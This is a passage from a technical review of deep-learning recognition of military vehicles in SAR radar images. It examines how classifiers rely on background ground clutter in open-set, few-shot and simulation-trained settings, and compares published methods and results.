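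### Open-set tests on military vehicles

Research on open-set vehicle recognition began with the same general methods. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reviews earlier work on MSTAR. Scherreik and colleagues used support vector machines with calibrated probabilities, Zeng and colleagues compared the feature statistics of test and training chips, and Inkawhich and colleagues used outside images during training. According to the paper, these methods ignore how a vehicle scatters the radar signal, which limits their precision and ability to generalise. A method based on the vehicle's scattering could also be less likely to rely on the grass around it.

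The work extends beyond SAR images. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) added a module for detecting unknown classes to a target classifier, and report better results than many open-set methods on DSIAC, a collection of infrared and visible images of vehicles. They believed theirs was the first open-set work on ATR, though Inkawhich and colleagues had published open-set work on radar in 2021. OpenMax is also still used, for example in *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), which applies it to range profiles. These record echo strength against distance without forming an image. *JointHRRP-Net* accepted 99.75% of the known targets and reached an AUROC of 90.53%, but these figures don't give the share of unknown targets it accepted at the same setting, which an operator would need.

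Oveis, Giusti and their colleagues have studied OpenMax for radar images in most detail. One of their papers, *Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach*, analyses its two possible errors, rejecting a known vehicle and accepting an unknown one. These errors arise partly from how OpenMax calculates the score for "unknown", which is the sum of everything it removes from the other scores. Moving a negative score towards zero makes that sum smaller, so a network with many strongly negative scores may never output "unknown". A network with only positive scores can instead reject known vehicles. Limiting the calculation to the highest few scores helps, but choosing the limit well requires some advance knowledge of the unknown types.

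Giusti and colleagues' method avoids that setting by using the relations between known types. For instance, the average BTR70 chip also scores 14.0 for the M2 but −19.1 for the M60 tank, so a chip that scores high for the BTR70 but doesn't follow this pattern is suspicious. This is a sensible extra check, but if some of the similarity between two types comes from similar ground, an unseen vehicle on that ground would partly reproduce the pattern.

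They trained on 630 chips of eight known types and withheld the 2S1 and BMP2 as unknown. Of the 538 test chips, 104 showed those two vehicles. Leaving some types out of a standard dataset is the usual way to make such a test, but it doesn't separate the vehicle from its background. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground, leaving out the 2S1 also leaves out its patch. A classifier might then reject the 2S1 because the ground is unfamiliar, and this would count as a success. The same classifier could still mistake a 2S1 parked on the T72's ground for a known type.

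The bias could also go the other way. In Li and colleagues' measurements, the BMP2 and BTR70 are among the four types with the brightest ground relative to the vehicle. If a classifier is trained on the BTR70 but not the BMP2, the similar brightness could push it towards labelling a BMP2 as a BTR70. But both are armoured carriers, so the similarity of the vehicles themselves could cause the same error.

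A better test would paste each unseen vehicle onto the background of every known type, much as Peng and colleagues did with known vehicles, and also onto backgrounds from elsewhere. If the background causes the false identifications, they should be more frequent on the known types' backgrounds, and the reported type should change with the background. If the reported type stays the same on every background, the vehicle's resemblance to that type is the more likely cause.

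#### OpenMax with LIME

In *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images*, Oveis, Giusti and colleagues combine OpenMax with the attribution method LIME. They compute an interpretability metric from LIME's output, and an analyst sees it next to the usual classification score. They also use the metric to study how vehicle features and irrelevant background correlations affect the classifications.

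In the worked example, such a metric could catch an error that the score does not reveal. The unseen vehicle and the real T72 on neutral ground both score 0.69, but the evidence lies on the grass for the unseen vehicle and on the tank for the T72. An analyst, or a second threshold, could reject chips whose evidence lies mostly on the ground. *LIME-Based Data Selection Method for SAR Images Generation Using GAN* applies this kind of rule to training data, discarding MSTAR chips whose positive evidence lies in the background and keeping those where it coincides with the target.

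However, LIME can make a texture that is spread across the field look unimportant, and hiding patches of the image can disturb the network. Adding up the evidence over the whole ground would solve the first problem but not the second. The rule would also reject a real T72 that the network had recognised mainly by its field. This would be a nuisance but arguably correct, since the network had little evidence about the vehicle.

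In the paper, OpenMax picks out the unknown chips for the network to learn from, while the LIME metric only selects chips of the old types. *Incremental Learning in Synthetic Aperture Radar Images Using Openmax Algorithm*, by Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, also uses OpenMax as the first step in learning new types. False identifications do more harm when the network learns this way, because a new vehicle that OpenMax accepts as a T72 never enters the set of chips from which the network could learn the new type.

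### Types missing at one angle

Collection conditions other than the ground can also point to known types. Shaya's partial-library experiment found a similar effect with the depression angle when some vehicle models had no training images at the test angle.

Shaya divided ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle models into four groups of ten and left out each group in turn from the second angle's training data. The ten models in that group had 230 training chips each, all at the first angle. The other 30 had 115 at each angle, so every model had the same total. The table gives results at the test angle, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

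| First angle and test angle | Accuracy when no model has images at the test angle | Accuracy on missing models when the other 30 have them | Accuracy on the other 30 | Missing models' chips assigned to the other 30 | Share of wrong answers that name one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 | 26.4 | 84 |
| 15° and 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 | 68.7 | 96 |
| 15° and 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 | 89.5 | 98 |

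At the 45° gap, accuracy on the missing models was 2.7% in the worst run. If the errors were random, 77% of them would be one of the 30 other models, which make up 30 of the 39 possible wrong answers. The actual share was 98%, so the networks hardly ever confused one missing model with another. The effect was much weaker at the 15° gap, presumably because the vehicles still looked enough like their training images.

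Every training chip at 60° showed one of the 30 models, so a classifier could rule out the other ten from the viewing angle alone. Similarly, if a patch of ground appeared only with a T72 in training, a classifier could use the ground to identify the vehicle.

But the experiment doesn't directly test unseen types, because the networks had seen all ten missing models at the other angle and had no way to answer "unknown". The angle also changes the vehicle's own echoes, so even a network that ignored the ground could have used the angle as a cue. Shaya's discussion describes the errors as confident, but the results give only accuracies and assignments, not the networks' confidence. A confidence threshold might have rejected many of these chips.

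Shaya proposes a remedy based on the radar's known angle. For each candidate type, software would compare the angle of the image with the nearest angle in the library and refer large gaps to an analyst. If the only candidate is the type that the network predicts, the software will usually find no gap, because in 98% of the errors at 60° the network predicts a model that has images at 60°. If all 40 models are candidates, the software refers every image taken at 60°. A type that is entirely unseen has no library entry to compare.

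### Unseen types that resemble known ones

A classifier that relies entirely on the vehicle can still misidentify an unseen type. Suppose the classifier's list contains the T72 but not the T64, a similar Soviet tank. The T64's echoes might add 3.5 to the "T72" score and 0.5 to each of the other scores. The probability of "T72" is then 0.69, the same as for the unrelated vehicle on the T72's ground, but in the T64's case removing the ground from the calculation does not change the probability.

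Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied such errors with photographs of aircraft, treating 50 variants as known and 50 as unknown. Among unknown images for which the classifier's confidence was at least 0.9, they measured the share that the open-set method accepted as known. With a maximum-softmax rule, this share was 48.4% for features from ResNet-50 and 86.9% for features from DINOv2, a stronger network. With the energy score, it was 92.8% for ResNet-50 and 98.2% for DINOv2.

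They conclude that better features can increase the risk. The evidence for this is less clear, because the two networks also differed in how many known aircraft they accepted. Under the softmax rule, the ResNet-50 version correctly identified and accepted only 10.1% of known aircraft, compared with 49.5% for DINOv2. A system that rejects nearly everything will also reject many unknown aircraft. Strong features still don't solve the problem, since the DINOv2 version accepted most of the high-confidence unknowns.

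Similar vehicles are harder to tell apart in radar images because they show so little detail. But confusion between similar vehicles is easier to anticipate than errors caused by the background, because a developer can look up which vehicles resemble a T72 and test the classifier on them. If the classifier relies on the background, it could label any vehicle a T72, even a truck, when the ground around it resembles the ground in the T72 training images.

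Chen and colleagues propose stricter checks before the software accepts a name. The image must lie close to training images of the named class, closer than to those of any other class, and most of its nearest neighbours must belong to that class. It must also lie clearly nearer to that class's average than to any other class's average. The lowest score on these checks determines the result, so a good score on one can't make up for failing another. The method combines this result with a measure of how far the image lies outside the pattern of all known classes. It cut the acceptance of unknown aircraft classified with high confidence to 7.1%, but it rejected 69.8% of the known aircraft.

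An army could hardly use a recogniser that rejects seven in ten of the vehicles it knows. The checks also depend on distances between features, so they don't remove the effect of the ground. If the features of a network trained on radar images include the field where the T72 was imaged, an unseen vehicle on that field lies closer to the T72's training chips in all of these comparisons.

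## Teaching a new vehicle type from few or simulated images

When an army fields a new vehicle, other armies may have only a handful of radar images of it, perhaps from a single flight, or none at all. They can still try to add it to a classifier. If they have a few measured chips, the software can compare each incoming chip with them. If they have none, developers can train the classifier on chips simulated from a computer model of the vehicle. In both cases the training images show the new vehicle on very little real ground, so a classifier that relies on the background could make errors.

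### Comparing a chip with a few examples

Few-shot recognition begins with a network trained on many images of known vehicle types to give images of the same type similar feature vectors. To add a new type, the software averages the feature vectors of its few labelled examples into a prototype. It then assigns each incoming image to the type with the nearest prototype. A test with five new types and five labelled examples of each is called "5-way 5-shot".

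Suppose the feature vector has only two numbers, one for the vehicle and one for the ground. The single labelled chip of a new tank has the vector (3, 4), and that of a new truck has (0, 0). Another chip shows the tank on the truck's field, so its vector is (3, 0). Its distance is 4 from the tank example and 3 from the truck example, so the software labels it a truck, the nearer of the two. If the network multiplied the ground number by a weight *w*, with 0 meaning that it ignored the ground, the distances would be 4*w* and 3, and the label would be correct only when *w* was below 0.75.

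More examples from the same field don't fix this error. Averaging five chips from that field removes some of the variation in viewing direction, but the tank's prototype still has a ground value of 4. If the chips came from five fields with ground values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average would be 2, and the software would identify the tank correctly.

The weight *w* comes from training on the old types. If the ground helped to identify those, the network probably gives it a large weight and relies on it for the new types too.

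### Background tests on new classes of everyday objects

The experiments that test this directly use ordinary photographs rather than images of military vehicles or radar images. In *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 27 classes of objects and animals and tested them on 20 others. They cropped every photograph by hand to a tight box around the object, so they could remove most of the background in training, testing or both. They used a cosine classifier, trained to identify the 27 training classes, and a prototypical network, trained on small few-shot tasks made from those classes. Both compare feature vectors by angle instead of distance. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy on the 20 new classes.

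| Method | Training photographs | Whole test photographs | Cropped test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | whole | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| Cosine classifier | cropped | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Cosine classifier | half of each | 62.9% | 69.0% |
| Prototypical network | whole | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Prototypical network | cropped | 53.3% | 61.2% |
| Prototypical network | half of each | 59.2% | 65.0% |

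Cropping the test photographs raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every case. Networks trained on crops also beat those trained on whole photographs, by 1.9 and 4.4 points, when both were tested on crops. Luo and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to rely on the background, a shortcut that fails on new classes.

That is likely, but a crop also makes the object larger in the network's input, which could help on its own. Training on crops may also just prepare a network for crops, although Luo and colleagues argue that the random cropping in ordinary training already does this. The school bus was the only vehicle among the 20 test classes, and training the cosine classifier on crops changed accuracy for that class by less than a point.

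They also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to match different crops of the same photograph. With a larger training set, this network scored 78.1% on whole photographs, compared with 80.2% for the cosine classifier, and 85.1% on cropped ones, compared with 82.9%. It did worse on animals that look different from different sides, such as sled dogs and ferrets, presumably because its training never links two views of the same kind of animal. A vehicle's radar image changes greatly with viewing direction, so a network trained this way might need many labelled chips even if it ignored the ground.

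Luo and colleagues propose finding the object automatically by searching for what the labelled images of a class have in common. This raised accuracy by about 2 points over averaging several crops. But ten radar chips from one flight have the field in common as well as the vehicle.

### Background tests on held-out car models

Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, tested networks on photographs with replaced backgrounds. Deep metric learning trains the same kind of feature space as few-shot recognition, and people use it to search for images of the same item. In one test, they trained networks on 98 car models and searched among photographs of 98 others. The other two tests used bird species and eBay products held out from training. Software cut out the main object in each test photograph and pasted it, at its original size, onto one of 100 pictures of plain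 colours, patterns and similar backdrops.

The accuracy measure is MAP@R. If the collection holds *R* other photographs of the same car model as a given photograph, the score is based on the *R* photographs nearest to it and reaches 100% only if all of them show that model. The table gives the range of scores across five training losses (the formulas that training minimises).

| Held-out classes | Original backgrounds | New backgrounds | Relative loss |
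|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 15.2–18.8% | 13.3–16.3% | 13–16% |
| Bird species | 18.3–20.7% | 10.9–12.9% | 36–40% |
| Products | 36.7–41.5% | 4.2–7.7% | 82–89% |

Kobs and Hotho report a loss of about 20% for cars, but the values in the table, which come from their own figures, are smaller. They suggest that the loss was smallest for cars because the photographs show each model in many places, so the background gives little information about the model. By contrast, birds appear in their usual habitats, and the photographs of a product often come from one seller in one setting.

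The products are probably closer than the cars to the case of a new military vehicle known from one flight, because their high original scores came largely from backgrounds that photographs of the same product shared. A few-shot test on radar chips would have the same flaw if the labelled and test chips came from the same field. This mistake is easy to make with MSTAR, because its training and test images show the vehicles at the same positions in the environment, according to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022).

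This also explains why the background lowered accuracy in Luo's experiment but raised it for the products. Background helps on a new class when the labelled examples and the test images share it, and misleads otherwise. A fair radar test would take the labelled chips of a held-out vehicle from one field and the test chips from another.

Some of the losses may come from the pasting itself, because the software missed up to a tenth of the object on average and an abstract pattern is an unusual background for a bird. The networks are also old, and the best MAP@R on the same held-out cars has since risen to 34.4%. *CouCE* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that score for a larger network with longer feature vectors. For 92.7% of its test photographs, the nearest other photograph shows the same car model.

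CouCE includes a component meant to remove background features. Adding it to an ordinary network raised the nearest-photograph score by 1.4 points for cars and 1.2 for birds. These results use the original test photographs, so they don't measure how much less the network depends on the background. Yuan and colleagues describe the product photographs as having clean backgrounds with little potential to mislead, but Kobs and Hotho found by far the largest loss on those photographs. A plain backdrop can still identify a product if only its seller uses that backdrop.

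The component would probably miss the radar shortcut. It treats a feature as background if the feature varies a lot within each class and little between classes. If each vehicle type stands on its own field, ground features vary little within each class and a lot between classes, so the component would keep them as information about the vehicle type.

### Training on simulated chips

When no measured chips of the new vehicle exist, a simulator can produce simulated ones from every direction and on any ground. The company Scalian has tested this for the French defence ministry on the ten MSTAR vehicles. Its networks train only on simulated chips for all ten types and are tested on measured ones. They choose only among those ten types, so the test does not include unknown vehicles.

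In the 2022 study, Camus and colleagues deliberately used ordinary 3D models from the internet, as an analyst without access to the vehicle might. Comparing them with photographs revealed many errors:

- The D7 bulldozer was 25 cm too wide, and its blade was in the air instead of on the ground.
- The ZIL131 truck was 40 cm too long and lacked its rear bumper and front winch.
- The BTR60's rear spoilers were too high, which created corner reflections that the measured chips don't show.
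- The simulator treated a log tied to the back of the ZSU23-4 as metal.

A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on these chips identified only 23.5% of the measured chips, or 43.1% if the training chips were randomly shifted. The best method from earlier research on SAMPLE scored 91.1% on that dataset but 20.3% here. SAMPLE has closely matched vehicle models, and its makers also shifted the measured chips to line up with their simulated partners. Nobody could make that shift in the field, because it requires knowing the vehicle's type in advance.

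Accuracy has improved a lot since then. The 2022 study reached 75.3% by randomising the training images, adding small disturbances designed to mislead the network, and averaging ten networks. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compared two simulators on the same 3D models. Accuracy was 80.6% after training on images from MOCEM, which looks for standard reflecting shapes such as plates and corners, and 86.4% with Salsa, which traces rays through up to five bounces. Training on both raised it to 87.9%. The way a simulator computes the vehicle's echoes evidently matters even when the ground is randomised. Many of the remaining errors were between similar tanks, with 20.4% of T72 chips labelled T62.

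Scalian develops both simulators, so an independent test would be useful. Camus and colleagues report similar results from a test on different vehicles and another radar, using data that the team that trained the networks had never seen, but they give no figures.

Training on simulated chips may work as well as training on measured chips of a slightly different variant of the vehicle. In the 2022 study, a network trained on one measured variant of the T72 identified 93.4% of test chips of that variant but only 71.6% of chips of other variants. The networks trained on simulated chips identified 77.2% of T72 chips. For the BMP2, training on one measured variant gave 67.7% on other variants, and training on simulated chips gave 80.2%. But the measured chips were used to train a single older network, while the simulated chips were used with the full training procedure. The variants may also have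 stood on different ground, so some of the drop in accuracy between them could come from the background.

Another approach uses a generative network to make simulated chips look measured. Lewis et al. and Camus et al. reached almost 95% this way. But the network has to learn from measured chips, and Camus et al. found that it could not improve simulated chips of vehicle types missing from its training data. The approach therefore doesn't work for a vehicle that nobody has imaged yet.

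### Changing the simulated ground

Simulated ground can reduce accuracy without creating a shortcut if it doesn't look like real ground. Camus and colleagues showed this in 2022 by changing the brightness of the simulated clutter and testing on the same measured chips. Of their four settings, −15 dB gave the highest accuracy, the 43.1% mentioned above, and was close to MSTAR's real average. At −20 dB, where the ground's amplitude was 56% of its amplitude at −15 dB, accuracy fell to 25.5%. Each setting applied to all ten vehicle types, so the loss probably reflects the mismatch with real ground and not a false link between ground and type.

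*Soft Segmented Randomization* describes a way to vary the ground in SAMPLE's simulated chips. The method fits three bell curves to each chip's brightness values, two for the ground and shadow and one for the vehicle. It then randomly changes the means of the two darker curves by up to 60% and their spreads by up to 40%. With this change alone, a ResNet-18's accuracy on measured chips rose from 52.5% to 90.2%, and with added noise it reached 94.7%. The gain doesn't come purely from varying the ground, because the method separates regions only by brightness and so also alters dim parts of the vehicle.

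The paper's second test used measured vehicles and their shadows, pasted onto real ground from elsewhere in the MSTAR collection. Peng and colleagues had run a similar test on networks trained on measured chips. The table compares accuracy on the pasted chips for the five network designs that both studies used.

| Network | Trained on measured MSTAR chips | Trained on simulated SAMPLE chips | Simulated chips with randomised ground and noise |
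|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 50.3% | 78.7% | 87.7% |
| AM-CNN | 48.8% | 82.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 41.7% | 79.7% | 93.5% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 23.4% | 55.0% | 91.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 33.2% | 62.5% | 91.8% |

Networks trained only on simulated chips did better on new ground than networks trained on measured ones. We would expect this if measured chips contain a link between vehicle and field that simulated chips lack, and networks learn it.

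However, the two tests differ. SAMPLE covers only 70° of azimuth and includes five types outside MSTAR's standard ten. *Soft Segmented Randomization* adjusted each vehicle's brightness to match its new ground, which kept the contrast between them roughly constant. Peng and colleagues left the vehicle's pixels alone, and had found that changing the ground's brightness by 3 dB was enough to cause large losses. This difference in pasting could explain much of the gap. Running both sets of networks on the same pasted chips would show whether it does.

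In a 2026 study, Camus and colleagues simulated each of 21,600 views on 30 ground surfaces to cover the different ways radar can bounce between vehicle and ground. They then trained on all 648,000 chips together. Accuracy on MSTAR reached 87%, little better than with the best single surface, but this approach doesn't require knowing the right surface in advance. It is also fast enough to use for a newly fielded vehicle. Salsa simulated the whole set in under four hours on one graphics card, whereas in 2022 MOCEM needed two weeks on two computers for a set with only one surface.

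### How a simulated background can become a shortcut

A simulator that places every vehicle on the same surface seems safe, but the preparation of the chips can make the ground informative again. *Soft Segmented Randomization* scales each chip so that its brightest pixel is 1, then converts each scaled amplitude *A* to

*I* = log₁₀(1 + 1000*A*) / log₁₀(1001)

The brightest pixel normally belongs to the vehicle. Suppose the ground has an amplitude of 1 everywhere, while one vehicle's brightest point is 20 and another's is 40. After scaling, the ground has an amplitude of 0.05 in the first chip and 0.025 in the second, so its *I* is 0.57 in the first and 0.47 in the second. A network could then tell the vehicles apart by the brightness of the grass. If the first vehicle later stands on soil with half the amplitude, its ground will also have an *I* of 0.47, like the second vehicle's. Randomising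 the ground's brightness in training would remove this cue, which may be partly why it helps.

The risk is greater when developers add one simulated type to a list of measured ones, as in one of the SAMPLE challenge problems. Simulated ground in SAMPLE has weaker speckle than measured ground, so a network could learn to identify the new type by weak speckle, which would work on every training chip. In use, every chip has measured ground, which the network saw only with the old types during training, so it would tend to mislabel the new vehicle as one of them. Shaya's networks made this kind of error with viewing angles when some vehicle models lacked training images at the test angle.

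Adding simulated chips of the old types would only partly help, because the new type would still never appear on measured ground. Developers could instead paste the simulated vehicle onto measured ground, or simulate all the types, as Camus and colleagues do. With pasting, the network could still rely on other differences between simulated and measured vehicles.

### Attribution maps and accuracy on new types

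For a new vehicle, an attribution check would be most useful if it could predict accuracy before any measured test images exist. Kobs and Hotho provide the closest evidence, although it concerns photographs. They calculate what share *a* of a map's total attribution falls on the object, and correct for the share *f* of the image that the object covers:

score = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

An attribution map spread evenly over the image scores 0, and one entirely on the object scores 1. Unlike scores based on the highest-ranked pixels, this one counts attribution spread thinly over the background. The average score was 0.49 to 0.52 for cars, 0.24 to 0.26 for birds and 0.07 to 0.13 for products. Categories with lower scores lost more accuracy in the background test.

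But that comparison covers only three collections, which differ in much more than background reliance. The score was less informative about individual networks. Kobs and Hotho retrained their networks on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, after which changing the background lowered MAP@R on held-out cars by less than 1%. Before retraining, the same change had lowered one network's MAP@R by 14%, yet its attribution score fell slightly after retraining, from 0.52 to 0.50, which would suggest more reliance on the background. Kobs and Hotho also computed the scores on photographs of the held-out classes, whereas a check made before deployment would have to use known types and predict accuracy on others.

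The radar studies offer less evidence. Melzer and colleagues report attribution maps and 99.26% accuracy on SAMPLE validation chips, but present them as separate results. *Soft Segmented Randomization* shows SHAP maps of a ResNet-18 after four kinds of training, for three vehicles, all on the training list. Without randomisation, the maps highlighted clutter and accuracy was 52.5%. With the full method, they highlighted the vehicle and accuracy was 94.7%. Adding noise alone also moved the highlight towards the vehicle, but accuracy was only 61.8%. An analyst who approved networks because their maps fell on the vehicle could have accepted both the noise-only network and the one trained with the full method.

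## Training experiments that reduce reliance on the background

If classifiers fail on new ground because they rely on the background, a network trained to rely on it less should do better there. But it may lose a little accuracy on matched test data, where the ground is a useful cue. A fair test of such training therefore needs both matched data and data from new ground.

### Cutting out the vehicle before training

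The most direct remedy is to delete the ground from every chip, in training and in use. With perfect masks, this certainly removes the ground's influence. Peng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MSTAR vehicles and shadows cut out with the SARbake masks. The network scored 97.3%, and changing the ground made no difference because the masks deleted the new ground too.

However, a SARbake mask comes from a 3D model of the correct vehicle, so making one for a new chip requires already knowing the vehicle's type. Peng and colleagues also tried an automatic segmentation method. With it, the network scored 95.2% on the matched test, but lost 40.9 points when they replaced the ground and 44.8 points when they brightened the ground by 3 dB. An ordinary ResNet-18 lost 56.7 and 51.0 points on the same two changes, so automatic segmentation prevented only about a quarter of the first loss and an eighth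 of the second.

*IRASNet* reports a similar problem with a ResNet and a domain-adversarial network (DANN), both trained on SAMPLE's simulated chips. The DANN learns features that don't reveal whether a training chip is an original or an altered copy. The table gives accuracy in per cent. To create the new ground, the team pasted measured vehicles and shadows onto rural and urban scenes from the MSTAR collection.

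| Network | Input | Simulated chips | Measured chips | Measured chips, new ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | whole chip | 99.9 | 91.3 | 89.2 |
| DANN | vehicle and shadow | 99.9 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| ResNet | whole chip | 99.9 | 93.8 | 87.7 |
| ResNet | vehicle and shadow | 99.8 | 70.1 | 58.8 |

Segmentation lowered accuracy on measured chips by over 20 points, and the networks that used it also lost more accuracy when the ground changed. *IRASNet* attributes this to the segmentation method's settings, which depend on the contrast between vehicle and ground. When a measured chip has low contrast, the method can remove much of the vehicle, which the network can't recover. The comparison is somewhat unfair to segmentation. The networks were trained on simulated chips, where the ground probably reveals little about the vehicle type, so segmentation had less reliance on the background to remove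 than it would in networks trained on measured chips.

A cut-out that keeps only the vehicle discards the shadow, but Heiligers and Huizing's network could still identify most vehicles from their shadows. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* proposes giving the network the vehicle's pixels together with a black-and-white mask of the shadow. The mask preserves the shadow's outline and its position relative to the vehicle, but removes the large difference in brightness between vehicle and shadow. However, the shadow's shape changes with the depression angle, so a network that learned to depend on it could do worse at new angles.

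### Pasting vehicles onto other ground

Developers can make the ground uninformative by showing each vehicle type on many kinds of ground, instead of deleting the ground. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided the MSTAR collection's empty scenes into 1,159 chips showing buildings, trees, roads, streams, car parks and grass. They split 175 of these into separate pools for training and testing. They used the SARbake masks to keep each vehicle and its shadow, and replaced everything else with a random chip from the appropriate pool.

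The table gives accuracy in per cent on five vehicle types, where guessing would score 20%. The last column gives the results when each vehicle chip appears in training on two different pieces of ground.

| Network | Original ground in training and test | New ground in test only | New ground in both | New ground in both, two per training chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPL | 98.1 | 38.6 | 91.5 | 96.0 |
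| ResNet-18 | 99.8 | 55.2 | 97.5 | 98.4 |
| A-ConvNet | 99.0 | 54.2 | 94.1 | 98.0 |
| Heiligers' network | 98.4 | 54.7 | 87.1 | 92.5 |

Geng and colleagues write that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%, but their table shows 39% to 55%. Pasting new ground into the training chips recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the test ground came from a separate pool. They don't report how the retrained networks did on the original chips, so any loss of accuracy on matched data is unknown.

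The recovery may also be partly an artefact of pasting. Each pasted vehicle has a seam where it meets the new ground, and the seam follows a mask drawn from a model of the correct vehicle. A network trained on pasted chips could learn to recognise the seam's shape, which would help it on pasted test chips but not on real ones. A simple control would be to fill the vehicle and shadow regions with noise and keep the seam. If a network trained on pasted chips still identified vehicle types better than chance on these chips, it would be using the seam.

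*Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) tested for a related artefact in networks that find vehicles in larger scenes. Such a network could learn to look for pasted objects instead of vehicles. The test scenes therefore included patchworks of measured MSTAR images, which contain many seams, and pasted houses and trees, which the network should ignore. The paper concludes that its networks did not exploit the pasting. This is reassuring for detection, but in recognition every vehicle has a seam around it, and a network could tell types apart by differences in the seam's shape.

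Geng and colleagues also tried removing only the brightness cue, much as Li and colleagues did by re-weighting the ground. They used JPEG chips of the 2S1, BRDM2 and ZSU23-4. At a depression angle of 30°, the ground is much brighter around the BRDM2 than around the 2S1. A ResNet-18 scored 97.2% on the JPEG chips, but only 65.3% when the test chips came from the raw radar data with balanced contrast. When the training chips also had balanced contrast, it scored 88.5%. The drop to 65.3% may partly reflect the change of image format, which also alters the vehicle's pixels. The 88.5% score is more useful because the training and test images match, and the 97.2% score probably overstated how well the network could recognise the vehicles themselves.

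### Contrastive alignment

A network that sees a vehicle on different ground may still compute different features each time, as long as it gives the right answer. Peng and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises these differences. For each training chip *x*, they make a copy *x*′ with the same vehicle and shadow. They fill the ground of the copy with random noise 80% of the time and with black otherwise. Both versions go through the network, and the loss is

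*L* = ½[CE(*x*) + CE(*x*′)] + *λA*

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct type a low probability. *A* measures how much the features in the last convolutional layer differ between the two versions, and *λ*, set to 1, controls its weight. If *D*ⱼ is the mean squared difference in feature map *j*, then for one pair of chips

*A* = Σⱼ *D*ⱼ² / Σⱼ *D*ⱼ

This formula puts most of the penalty on the feature maps that react most to the ground. If two feature maps have differences of 4 and 1, the ordinary average is 2.5, and the first map contributes 80% of it. *A* is instead 17/5, or 3.4, and the first map contributes 94%.

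Peng and colleagues took networks already trained on MSTAR and trained them further with this loss. Each cell in the table gives the value for ordinary training, followed by the value for the new method. The losses are in percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy on original chips | Loss with new real ground | Loss with ground 3 dB brighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% → 98.0% | 47.6 → 0.9 | 50.8 → 4.8 |
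| AM-CNN | 97.7% → 97.6% | 48.9 → 0.5 | 34.6 → 3.4 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% → 96.5% | 69.7 → −0.1 | 72.7 → 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 98.4% → 97.1% | 56.7 → 1.1 | 51.0 → 17.5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% → 95.5% | 72.7 → 4.8 | 68.4 → 19.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% → 97.8% | 64.8 → 3.7 | 54.4 → 21.5 |

This is strong evidence that reliance on the ground caused most of the failures on swapped ground. The vehicles' pixels were the same before and after the change in training, and the networks had never seen the real ground used in the test. The clutter's Shapley share also fell below 10% in every network. Accuracy on the original chips fell slightly, as we would expect if the networks had stopped using a useful cue. The seam is less of a concern here than in Geng's experiment because the original chip has no seam and its copy does, so the training loss discourages features that respond to the seam.

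But the alignment term contributed little of the improvement. In tests on ResNet-18, training on the altered copies without it lowered accuracy on new ground by only about 4 points, compared with a gain of about 54 points over ordinary training. Giving extra weight to the most sensitive feature maps added only 0.26 points. The choice of fill mattered much more. Compared with mixing noise and black, using just one of them lowered accuracy by over 2 points, and using just the other lowered it by over 37.

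The method did less well when *IRASNet* applied it to simulated SAMPLE chips and tested it on measured ones. *IRASNet* compared it with DANN and two networks that learn where the vehicle is, HDANet (from *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*) and its own network, IRASNet. IRASNet learns from masks, which it needs only during training, to predict the location of the vehicle and shadow. It then multiplies its features by the predicted map to suppress the rest. In the table, the clutter share is the clutter's part of the total SHAP attribution, ignoring signs, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

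| Method | Clutter share | Measured chips | New ground | Ground 3 dB brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 36% | 91.5 | 86.5 | 64.5 |
| Contrastive alignment | 28% | 86.2 | 84.7 | 45.1 |
| HDANet | 20% | 88.9 | 87.7 | 62.5 |
| IRASNet | 6% | 96.0 | 93.4 | 70.4 |

Contrastive alignment lost only 1.5 points of accuracy on new ground, compared with 5.0 for DANN, but its accuracy there was still lower than DANN's. It also lost 41 points when the ground became brighter. It may be able to do better than this, because its developers had tuned it for measured chips and the *IRASNet* team had an interest in their own method doing best.

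The clutter share was a poor guide to robustness. IRASNet's share was a sixth of DANN's, but the two networks lost almost the same number of points on brighter ground, 25.6 and 26.9. HDANet had a higher clutter share than IRASNet but lost less on new ground. One explanation is that IRASNet needs contrast with the ground to find the vehicle, even if it doesn't use the ground to identify the type. In that case, an attribution map of ordinary chips could show a small clutter share even though the network still depended on the ground.

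### The causal regulariser

Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, start from a diagram of causes. In it, a network extracts both vehicle features *X*_f and background features from a chip, and both affect the predicted type *Y*. They want the effect of the vehicle features alone, written *P*(*Y* | do(*X*_f)), where "do" means setting the features by intervention instead of merely observing them. A standard formula from causal statistics, the backdoor adjustment, gives this effect as an average over groups of features *F*ᵢ:

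*P*(*Y* | do(*X*_f)) = Σᵢ *P*(*Y* | *X*_f, *F*ᵢ) *P*(*F*ᵢ)

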